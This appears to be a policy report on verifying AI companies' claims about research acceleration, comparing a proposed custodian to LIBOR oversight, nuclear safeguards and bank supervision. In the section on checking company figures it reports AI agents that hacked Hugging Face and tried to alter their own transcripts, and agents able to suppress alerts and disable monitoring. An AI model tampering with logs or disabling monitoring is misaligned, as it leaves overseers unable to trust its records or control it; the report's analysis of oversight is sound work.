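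During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks had a strong reason to submit low figures. The BBA published each bank's submission, and a high one could suggest to the market that lenders thought the bank was in trouble. Barclays was especially exposed because it had declined government support, and its consistently high submissions worried the Bank of England (Levy Institute, 2024). In May 2008 The Wall Street Journal reported claims that banks were understating three-month LIBOR by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, according to McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*. On a $1 million loan, a difference of 0.25 percentage points changes the interest by $2,500 a year.

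Some banks also misreported to make money. *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), published by Boston University, explains that they held derivatives whose value depended on LIBOR, so moving the rate slightly could be profitable. In September 2006, well before the crisis, a Barclays trader in New York asked the person who submitted the bank's rates to keep three-month LIBOR from rising above 5.39% for a few days because the bank had a big position. Traders wanted higher or lower rates depending on their bets, so anyone watching for a steady bias in one direction could have missed the manipulation.

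The BBA's staff had heard plenty about the false rates. *BBA and BoE aware of banks submitting false rates*, a Risk.net report on a later trial, describes two former BBA officials acknowledging that the organisation understood the problem well. In 2007, a representative of HSBC called the rate-setting process "a bloody mess and most certainly not a science". According to *The Libor scandal*, a paper from the Political Economy Research Centre, Barclays raised concerns with the BBA and a US regulator without admitting its own part, and one of its employees phoned the New York Fed.

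The BBA had no way to prove that a particular submission was false. Banks were lending less to each other, so submissions increasingly relied on judgement, and there was often no loan to compare them with. The BBA also had little reason to look for proof, because its members were the banks it would have had to accuse. According to an internal audit by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, submitting rates and running the benchmark were not regulated activities, so the FSA wasn't watching closely either.

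The Journal got further by comparing LIBOR with the price of insurance against a bank's default, which the banks did not report themselves. Even this was inconclusive, because LIBOR and insurance prices measure somewhat different things. The BBA insisted that LIBOR was still reliable, and Barclays did not settle with British and American authorities until June 2012, when it paid about $450 million. The Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published* recommended regulating the process, taking it away from the BBA and making banks support their submissions with transaction evidence.

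Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads has the same weakness as a bank's LIBOR submission in 2008, because it depends on someone's judgement of how much human direction each task received. A custodian needs to check such judgements against evidence that the company didn't produce for its report.

### Checking a company's figures

A custodian should first set fixed definitions, because otherwise a company can report a low number without lying. For example, a company could move much of its work from "leads" to "collaborates" on the scale Anthropic used by having staff approve every intermediate step. If the staff approved without reading, the research itself would be unchanged. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI permission lists, where human approval can be perfunctory. A good definition would therefore specify what counts as human direction, perhaps by requiring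 evidence that people sometimes reject or change the work. Fixed definitions don't stop a company from inventing the number, though, and they go out of date as AI creates new kinds of research work.

A custodian with access to raw logs can check whether the company applied the definition honestly. The custodian should choose the sample itself. If a company has mislabelled 5% of its tasks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the company deleted those tasks before the custodian drew the sample, the chance is zero. Logs can also be wrong without the company's knowledge. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and Bonta's lawsuit cites an OpenAI disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could pass on such logs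 in good faith and still understate what its AI systems had done.

Compute and payroll records help reveal missing logs. Companies keep these records for budgeting, planning and tax, and a false figure would have to match the records of chip suppliers, cloud providers and employees' banks. If invoices show that a company paid for 100 units of computing and its logs account for only 90, the custodian can ask about the other 10, much as nuclear inspectors reconcile a state's declared material with what they find. This comparison works well for detecting hidden activity, but it is poor at detecting false labels, because a company could classify the computing used by its research agents as ordinary experiments without changing the total. The comparison would also miss gains in efficiency. If research agents came to need half as much computing for the same work, a company could double its automated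 research without changing its computing bill or its payroll.

Employees would probably notice such a change, which is a good reason to survey them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run the surveys with a standard method. Outsiders can also promise anonymity more credibly than a manager can. But staff who own shares may have the same motives as the company. People who have used AI tools for years may also report smaller gains as they come to expect more, so a survey could show no acceleration while the tools keep improving. Surveys can also miss small, secretive teams. If 20 of a company's 2,000 researchers work on its most automated project, a random survey of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. A custodian that knew about the project could survey everyone on it, but the company might not disclose that the project exists.

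Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden project, a deleted log or an instruction to relabel computing, which makes them the best check on deliberate deception. California's SB 53 gives special protection only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed false compute figures would usually fall outside this group, and so would most researchers. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protected group when they amended the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes for weakening the law. Other employees who report violations can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

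Covered employees get substantial help in court. For instance, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But to be protected, the employee must have had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53 or posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A report that research had doubled in speed might meet neither test. The employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include a nonprofit custodian, so a law giving the evidence to one would need to protect employees who speak to it, as aviation authorities protect people who report incidents.

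### When a company chooses not to measure

These checks work less well when a company has not measured how much AI is speeding up its research. A whistleblower could reveal that managers had cancelled a measurement, but not what it would have shown. SB 53 leaves companies considerable room to avoid measuring. It requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess such risks, but each company writes its own framework and can keep its promises vague.

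*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's basic design, in which companies devise their own safety practices and government checks their claims. It argues that this design can produce evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules, but lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. The state would have to name the measurements it wants, at least for acceleration, because officials can't verify a claim that no company has made.

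Some companies could truthfully say they have no figures. Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible to report and think headcount and compute distribution are nearly as easy, because companies already hold the data. A frontier developer that claimed not to know how much it spends on computing would not be believable. Subversion incidents and defects in AI-generated work are much harder to track, and a company might need new monitoring systems to count them. So the excuse in Dye's model is least believable for spending and most believable for evidence about whether people still control the research.

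A custodian could restore the pressure to disclose by treating a missing figure as the worst plausible one. In the earlier example, it would assume a speed-up of 3 for any company that didn't report, so every company with a lower figure would have a reason to measure and prove it. This seems fair for spending and headcount. But for incidents, it would punish companies that had tried and failed to build good monitoring, and a count of zero could mean that a company had looked carelessly. For incidents, the custodian would do better to run its own sabotage tests of the company's monitoring.

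## How do nuclear inspectors protect what states declare to them?

A custodian that draws its own samples and runs its own tests will see much that a company wants to keep private. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for more than half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. To carry out these checks, called safeguards, it has to know what material each state has, where it is and something about how the plants work. Most states accept safeguards because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.

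### What states declare

The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state first lists all its nuclear material, apart from ore that it is still mining or processing. It then reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and sends a full material balance whenever a plant takes stock. For every plant, it also describes the capacity, location, general layout, route that material takes through the equipment, and how the operator accounts for the material. In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2016) calls such declarations the basis of its verification work.

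Before the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked whether a declaration was correct and had little power to find out whether it was complete. This weakness became clear in 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a second agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's description of the strengthened system, states under the protocol make an expanded declaration about their whole nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access.

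States have good reasons to worry about where the information they declare goes, because a competitor could copy a centrifuge design and a thief could use a site map. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces a letter of complaint from Iran, which had asked the agency as early as 2005 to consider the threat of armed attack on its nuclear plants. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although that doesn't show that they used the agency's data.

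### The rules on secrecy

The oldest rule is Article VII.F of the agency's founding Statute, as quoted by Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2021). It forbids the agency's head and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector presumably couldn't use it to justify hiding a discovery from the agency. Staff also may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, including their own governments.

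Paragraph 5 of the model agreement bars the agency from passing on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the work requires. It can also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

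Paragraph 8 limits what the agency collects. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum they need to do their job. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read it on the state's premises, and the state doesn't have to send the agency a copy as long as the documents stay available for further inspection. The IAEA template also lets a state ask for a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without studying the machinery inside.

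These limits suited inspections of declared material at agreed points. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could visit many more places, including buildings with no nuclear material in them, so states wanted more protection. Article 7 gives states managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. An operator might cover a control panel or lead inspectors along a particular route. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs from the committee's records how the negotiators arrived at the wording.

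The hardest question was which reasons should allow a state to hide things from inspectors. Germany wanted to include "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified, and the negotiators left the word out. They also dropped "national security", which Australia had first suggested and later thought too open to interpretation. A state can request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to stop the spread of information that would help someone build nuclear weapons. Germany had argued for the last reason with centrifuges in mind. It pointed out that four countries had agreed in the late 1950s to classify centrifuge technology, and called this one of the most effective steps ever taken against proliferation. Sam McCandlish used the same logic to defend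 Anthropic's redactions, arguing that the details could help others accelerate.

Managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. As Rosenthal and colleagues read the record, the state decides which items are commercially sensitive, but the agency decides which activities are necessary. A state can therefore cover a machine, but if inspectors still can't rule out secret enrichment, the state must find another way to satisfy them.

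Timing is a weak point because short notice makes it harder to hide wrongdoing but also leaves little time to agree on what to cover. Under the protocol, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection, and less in exceptional cases. States can name sensitive places in advance, though they don't have to. In field trials, inspectors who sought access to places on a site at very short notice got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. This suggests that protecting secrets need not cause much delay when the state cooperates, though a state with something to hide might behave differently.

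Article 15 requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, including conditions of employment and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Japan had wanted more detail and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Confidentiality Annex has separate parts on handling information, staff conduct, on-site inspection and breaches. The agency's staff argued against writing practical measures into a treaty because the measures would need constant updating. That argument is even stronger for AI, where both the evidence and the methods of stealing it change quickly. But rules that are easy to update are also easy to weaken, so it matters that the staff cannot change the regime without the Board's approval.

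### Secrecy in daily work

According to Iran's letter, which cites two Board papers from 1997, a state can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency then can't declassify it without the state's consent. Reports by the agency's head to the Board usually have a weaker label, "restricted distribution". Iran complained that more than 1,000 users from all the member states could read these reports on the agency's website for governments. Inside the agency, staff see only what they need for their work, but once a report goes to governments, many more people can soon read it, and the agency has much less control over them.

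Staff take an oath when they join, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave. Departing employees must confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to disclose or profit from what they learned. During the negotiations, Brazil pointed out how hard it would be to prosecute an inspector who talked after leaving. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by agency staff as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea wanted an independent commission to monitor the regime. The negotiators put neither idea into Article 15. In 2021 Iran was still asking for a confidentiality commission like the one the chemical weapons inspectorate has.

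A state also has some control over who inspects it. The agency's head proposes each inspector by name, with their nationality, qualifications and grade. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can still object after accepting. If it refuses or objects, the agency has to propose someone else. This lets a state keep out anyone it suspects of working for a rival, but it could also use the right to remove the most capable inspectors. The only remedy in the IAEA template is for the agency's head to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections.

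In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty of secrecy, but Iran has complained about leaks for two decades. Neither source is neutral, because the US Department of Energy funded the Rosenthal review and Iran was under investigation for much of that time. They may also be counting different things, since a government can leak a restricted report to a journalist without any inspector breaching secrecy.

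Outsiders see little of the underlying data. The agency tells each state the results of inspections there, reports to the Board once a year on safeguards worldwide, and publishes a short statement of its main conclusions. Its report for 2007, which Rosenthal and colleagues summarise, covered 82 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 47 of them remained in peaceful use. For the other 35 it could say this only of declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material and activities. A custodian of acceleration evidence could copy this distinction, because finding nothing wrong in the records it received is a much weaker result than looking for missing records and finding none.

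According to Iran's letter, its arrangements with the agency allow publication of a list of facilities and of the amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms". This unit weights material by its importance for safeguards, but it also hides detail. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. So 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 4 effective kilograms (100 × 0.2²), and so does 1,600 kg enriched to 5%. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell which of these stocks the state had.

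Iran objects that the agency's reports go much further, giving quantities in grams and details of construction at its plants. It argues that the agency needs its consent to publish such details. Paragraph 5 gives this argument some support, since it doesn't expressly let the Board publish the specific information it receives. But if every state could veto publication, the public would learn least about the states under the most suspicion. Any custodian that needs a company's permission to publish would have the same problem.

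McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, also criticise the agency for demanding openness from others but not practising it. Researchers could find some of its documents in American and British archives while the agency kept its own copies locked in Vienna. Even its transparency policy had been secret for 19 years, and none of this secrecy protected centrifuge designs. An inspectorate that may be punished for disclosing too much, but rarely for disclosing too little, will probably keep many harmless papers secret as well.

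### How inspectors account for uranium

The agency can publish so little and still be believed partly because inspectors are checking something they can measure. They divide a plant into areas and, for each area, compare the material that should be there with the material that is there:

$$
\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}
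$$

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If the operator measures 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

That doesn't mean anyone stole 2 kg, because every measurement is slightly wrong. If the typical error is 1 kg for each stocktaking and 0.5 kg for each of the two flows, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is

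$$
\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ kg}
$$

A gap of 2 kg is therefore unremarkable, while a gap of 6 kg would need an explanation because it is almost four times the typical error. This is why the agency has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. But a state that diverted 2 kg would produce the same figures as one that measured imperfectly, and the problem grows with the size of the plant. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 8 kg, roughly the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb.

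Inspectors check the operator's figures by taking their own samples and testing the accuracy of the scales. They use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They can also compare one plant's shipping records with another's records of what it received. These measures supplement the accounts, which the IAEA (2014) expected to remain "at the core" of safeguards even as it changed how it planned inspections.

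### Research speed can't be weighed

The equation works because uranium doesn't appear or disappear without a cause. Reactors turn some of it into other elements, but physicists can calculate how much, and the accounts record these changes. Nothing in AI research behaves like this. Measuring a speed-up means comparing the progress a company made with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. Two inspectors who weigh the same canister should agree to within a known error, but METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence behind their figure for Anthropic.

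Copying makes the difference larger. Removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount there, but if a company copies its best model to an undeclared research project, the declared records still balance because the original is still there.

Computing chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, because they are hard to make and inspectors can count them. Checking a company's computing against its logs can help inspectors find a hidden project, but they can't use it to measure how much useful research each chip-hour produced.

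A digital fingerprint could also do part of the job of a seal. Each day, a company could give the custodian a fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the logs. The custodian could then leave the logs with the company, much as inspectors leave sealed containers at a plant. But inspectors can measure what is in a container before they seal it, while a fingerprint would only prove that the logs hadn't changed since it was made, even if they were false from the start.

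### When the evidence is the secret

Nuclear inspectors can usually get the information they need without learning what a plant's operator wants to keep secret. To find out whether uranium is missing from an enrichment plant, they need to know how much went in and came out, but not how a centrifuge rotor works. Managed access and special accounting boundaries both depend on this separation.

A custodian could try to draw a similar boundary around a company's research. It would record the staff and computing the company used and how much its models improved, without reading about any experiments. The custodian might well detect acceleration this way, but it couldn't determine the cause. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was roughly this kind of measurement. To improve on METR's rough guess about how much of the speed-up came from AI use, a custodian would need evidence about which ideas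 came from AI agents, how much human help the agents needed and what computing they used. That evidence would reveal the research methods the boundary was supposed to protect.

The cause of a speed-up matters because it changes the forecast. A company that has sped up by hiring more people may soon run out of people to hire. If AI systems are doing research that makes the next systems better at research, the speed-up could keep growing. An outside measurement might look the same in both cases for a while.

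The rule about collecting only the minimum is also harder to apply to evidence of AI acceleration. Nuclear safeguards exist only to verify that states don't divert material to weapons, so inspectors and states can argue about whether a particular document serves that purpose. Acceleration evidence has no equally clear purpose. A custodian needs fairly little information to report each company's rate of progress, but far more if it also has to judge whether people still control the research. The purpose can also be too narrow. Cotra complained that every question in METR's work needed an obvious link to misalignment. A law that created a custodian would therefore need to define the questions the custodian must answer before it could sensibly limit the custodian's access.

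Other parts of the nuclear system would transfer more easily, though each would need some adjustment:

| Nuclear practice | Version for acceleration evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read sensitive designs on site | The custodian examines logs and computing records at the company | The custodian needs its own software to search the logs, and must be sure the company hasn't altered it |
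| A state can reject a named inspector | A company can reject an assessor with ties to a rival | Few people have the expertise, so a few rejections could exclude most of them |
| Staff see only what they need | Each assessor sees only the records for their question | People who see only part of the evidence may miss a pattern |
| Secrecy continues after employment | Former assessors face legal penalties for disclosure | An assessor who joins an AI company can use an idea without disclosing it |
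| The state decides what is sensitive, the inspectorate what is necessary | The company can hide details, but the custodian decides whether it has seen enough | Someone must be able to act if the company still refuses |

### Treaties, states and companies

The nuclear rules apply to states, which agreed to them by treaty. A state that makes inspection impossible can be reported to the Board and the UN Security Council, but an AI company that invites an assessor can decline to invite them back. Legislators could change this in their own jurisdictions, as California and the EU have begun to do, but an international inspectorate would still need governments to agree to it.

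The United States and China, the governments whose agreement matters most, have never accepted comprehensive nuclear safeguards, which are for states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and exclude their weapons programmes. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) records that the Additional Protocol the US president sent to the Senate for approval allowed the government to exclude activities of direct national security significance. A similar exception for AI could remove the most important research from inspection, because both countries see advanced AI as a matter of national security.

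Companies hold the AI evidence, but this is less of an obstacle. Companies run many nuclear plants too, and the state acts as an intermediary between them and the inspectors. In the United States, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to physically send its sensitive information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The NRC considers both the owner's competitive position and the country's promise to cooperate with inspectors. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where the company must keep the documents ready for inspectors. If it refuses, it gives the company at least ten days' notice before sending the information to the IAEA.

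This procedure gives the company a chance to protect its secrets, but not the final decision. It could work for AI even without an international body. A national regulator could hear a company's objections and then decide whether the custodian reads a record on site, receives a copy or doesn't need it. But the regulator would have to understand the record well enough to decide, and AI companies currently have no regulator with the NRC's powers and long experience.

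### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

In the best-known proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. This agency would inspect systems, require audits and limit the deployment of dangerous models. They suggested tracking computing and energy use, which would reveal relatively little about a company's methods. They didn't explain how inspectors would protect what they saw inside the systems.

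Yonadav Shavit addressed that problem in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the company would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced that model. Governments would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them. The scheme is meant to keep a company's models, data and training settings confidential. If it worked, it could show that a company had followed an agreed rule about training, but not whether a person or an AI system had thought of the training method, so it would help much less with evidence of acceleration.

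In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argued that the problems of checking an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had already managed, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware that protected privacy. Governments would also need to build an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could quickly close the gaps once they had the political will. The strongest objection to creating a powerful inspectorate now also concerns privacy, since companies and governments would be asked to open their data centres before anyone had shown that inspectors could check them without learning too much.

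## How do bank supervisors keep secrets, and what has secrecy cost?

American bank supervisors can look at nearly anything in a bank, and the law then limits what they, the bank and everyone else may reveal. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, try to answer a narrow question and learn little else. Bank supervision is the nearest existing model for a custodian of acceleration evidence because, in both cases, the secrets belong to private companies and somebody has to judge whether they point to danger.

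Three federal agencies do most US bank supervision. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and some banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

### Who owns an examiner's findings

Confidential supervisory information is the legal term for what a supervisor learns or writes about a bank. The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers examination reports, supervisory assessments, letters between examiners and the bank, and anything derived from them. If a bank's board minutes quote an examiner, that passage is confidential too. All of this information "remains the property of the Board" of Governors, and anyone who holds it generally needs written permission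 from the Board's general counsel to disclose it.

A bank therefore can't reveal its own rating. According to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, the ban covers disclosure to the bank's liability insurers, potential buyers and private litigants with a subpoena. This prevents the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, because outsiders can't infer anything from a bank's silence when every bank has to stay silent. A law on AI could instead let companies publish the custodian's verdict on them, which would make those that kept quiet look worse.

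The rule still lets a bank publish its own facts. A document the bank wrote for its own business isn't confidential in the bank's hands unless it contains supervisory information, though the supervisor's copy is confidential. An AI company under a similar rule could publish how it divides its computing power, but not the custodian's assessment of it.

Banks can show supervisory information to their directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who agree in writing to protect it. The Federal Reserve can pass it to other bank supervisors without waiting for a request. Most other government bodies that want it have to explain why they can't get it elsewhere and promise to keep it secret. Anyone who receives a subpoena for it must normally tell the Federal Reserve Board and refuse to hand it over unless a federal court orders it after the Board has had a chance to object.

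The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its Exemption 8 lets them withhold matter "contained in or related to" reports on the examination or condition of a bank. An AI agency without an equivalent would have to rely largely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which protects a company's submissions more clearly than the agency's own conclusions.

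Lawyers' advice gets separate protection. A company that shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it from its opponents in court. A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), makes an exception for bank supervisors, so a bank can give them its lawyers' advice and still withhold it from everyone else. A similar exception would matter a great deal for AI companies. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would be unwise to give a custodian its lawyers' account of the incident if the state could then demand a copy.

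### Candour and runs

Supervisors give two reasons for secrecy. One is that it encourages candour, since a banker who expects a problem to become public has a reason not to tell the examiner about it. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* makes this point about routine annual examinations, arguing that publishing them could make it harder for a supervisor to collect information.

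But secrecy may not be enough to get banks to tell the truth. *Disclosure of stress test results*, a theoretical working paper, considers a supervisor that keeps its findings secret but whose interventions the market can see. In this model, banks tell the truth only if the supervisor is lenient about what they admit. Investors expect this leniency and charge the bank more for loans that no government insures, which makes honesty even more expensive. A supervisor that publishes its findings has to spend more on monitoring and demands too much capital. So a custodian could keep every secret and still feel pressure to go easy on companies to keep them talking, especially if, like METR at Anthropic, it needs an invitation.

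A bank can't refuse an examination, and obstructing one is a federal crime. Banks are probably candid with examiners as much because the law compels them as because examiners keep their secrets, so a promise of confidentiality might achieve less at an AI company that could decline to answer.

The other reason for secrecy is the danger of a run. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay all its depositors at once. Suppose it can raise $60 at short notice for every $100 of deposits. A bad rating might reflect a loss of only $2 per $100, which the bank could easily absorb, but a depositor who expects more than 60% of the others to withdraw their money should withdraw first. News of the rating can therefore cause a bank to fail even when the loss itself would not have.

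### Publishing the 2009 stress tests

In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, supervisors published detailed findings about individual banks. They had estimated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, would lose if the recession were deeper than forecasters expected. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) explains that supervisors departed from their usual secrecy because they believed greater clarity would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence.

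Supervisors made the results comparable by giving every company the same table of loss rates to start from. In the worse scenario, for example, the assumed losses over two years were 21–28% on subprime first mortgages and 18–20% on credit card lending. A company could use a lower rate if it had evidence that its own loans were safer. Supervisors then checked each company's figures against detailed data on its loans and against their own benchmarks, and published their own estimates instead of the company's.

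In the worse scenario, the 19 companies would have lost about $600 billion over two years. Nine already had enough capital to stay above the supervisors' targets despite those losses. The other ten were short by $185 billion as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their capital and their financial results in early 2009 had already covered $110.4 billion of that, which left $74.6 billion to raise. By November those ten had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2009), which also credited the release of the stress test results with raising public confidence.

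In a 2010 study, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined share prices around the announcement. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and shares fell further at banks whose gaps were larger than expected. The economists concluded that the tests helped calm the panic by producing information the market lacked. The share prices are decent evidence that the size of the gaps was news to investors. The evidence that the tests calmed the panic is weaker, because investors also knew that the Treasury was offering capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately.

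Before the bank stress test results came out, nobody could be sure they wouldn't start a run. In *Should bank stress test results be public*, Keith Hennessey (2009), a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush, weighed a small chance of panic against a much larger chance of slightly better-informed markets and favoured releasing the results. Regulators had reportedly given the banks their results in private and planned to wait ten days before publishing them. Hennessey thought policymakers tend to overestimate how much control they have, and he doubted the regulators could keep the results secret that long.

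### When disclosure backfires

*Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013), the standard review of the theory, describes several ways publishing accurate information can do harm.

Disclosure can stop banks from sharing risk. Suppose one of ten banks is about to lose $10 billion and nobody knows which. All ten would agree to contribute $1 billion each to cover the loss. If a supervisor names the bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to join, and the unlucky bank bears the whole loss.

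Disclosure can also change how banks and investors behave. As Goldstein and Sapra note, banks may make worse decisions because the market is watching, such as choosing assets that look good in the test over assets that are worth more. Investors may overreact to a public announcement because each expects the others to react. Traders may stop doing their own research once an official figure exists, and supervisors, who learn from market prices, would lose a source of information. The same could happen with AI if groups such as Epoch AI stopped making their own estimates of progress because a custodian was publishing one.

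Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing stress-test results, because they think it makes the financial system more stable, even if it leads some banks to make worse decisions. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they would keep the supervisors' models secret, so that banks couldn't "study to the test", and publish each bank's exposures in detail, so that the market could see whether a bank had cheated. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, proposed in October 2025 to publish its models and scenarios for public comment.

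A custodian would face the same choice. If it never explained how it measures acceleration, nobody could challenge its figures. But if a company knew which research tasks were in the test, it could train its models on them. The custodian could publish the kinds of tasks and the scoring method, and keep the tasks themselves secret until it had replaced them.

### What depositors at Silicon Valley Bank couldn't see

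Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology companies and their investors. Its holding company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. The bank invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers could lose money if the bank failed.

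Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew much more about its problems than its customers did. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review reports that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding is a formal demand that a bank fix something, and 12 of the 31 required immediate attention. In May 2022, supervisors told the company that its risk management was "not effective". From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by loosening the tests' assumptions. On 1 December 2022 the bank's examiners warned senior officials that funding was its greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, according to the Federal Reserve.

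None of this led to quick action:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Moved the company into the programme for banks with over $100 billion in assets |
| Late 2021 | Considered rating its governance deficient, but decided they lacked support because an earlier team had just rated it satisfactory |
| August 2022 | Issued the first ratings under the new programme, including the deficient one |
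| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk, after noting weaknesses in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement after more than seven months |

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, so SVB was losing deposits more than 30 times as fast. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

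Publishing the supervisors' views might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* records that supervisors rated the bank's liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, "strong" from 2017 to 2021, so publishing only the ratings would have reassured depositors about the weakness that later caused the bank to fail. Publishing the findings would have been more useful, but a list of 31 problems released in December 2022, when deposits were already falling, might have started the run three months early. If the findings had been published in 2021, customers would have had time to leave gradually and managers would have had time to sell securities before rates rose. Disclosure was probably safest then, while the evidence was still incomplete and supervisors were waiting for more.

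Depositors had some warning, so secrecy wasn't the only reason they were surprised. The company's public accounts showed large unrealised losses on its securities, but few customers acted on them.

Secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't challenge the supervisors' ratings. The people who checked the supervisors' work were also inside the Federal Reserve. Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022. Some of those staff had also helped decide the bank's ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

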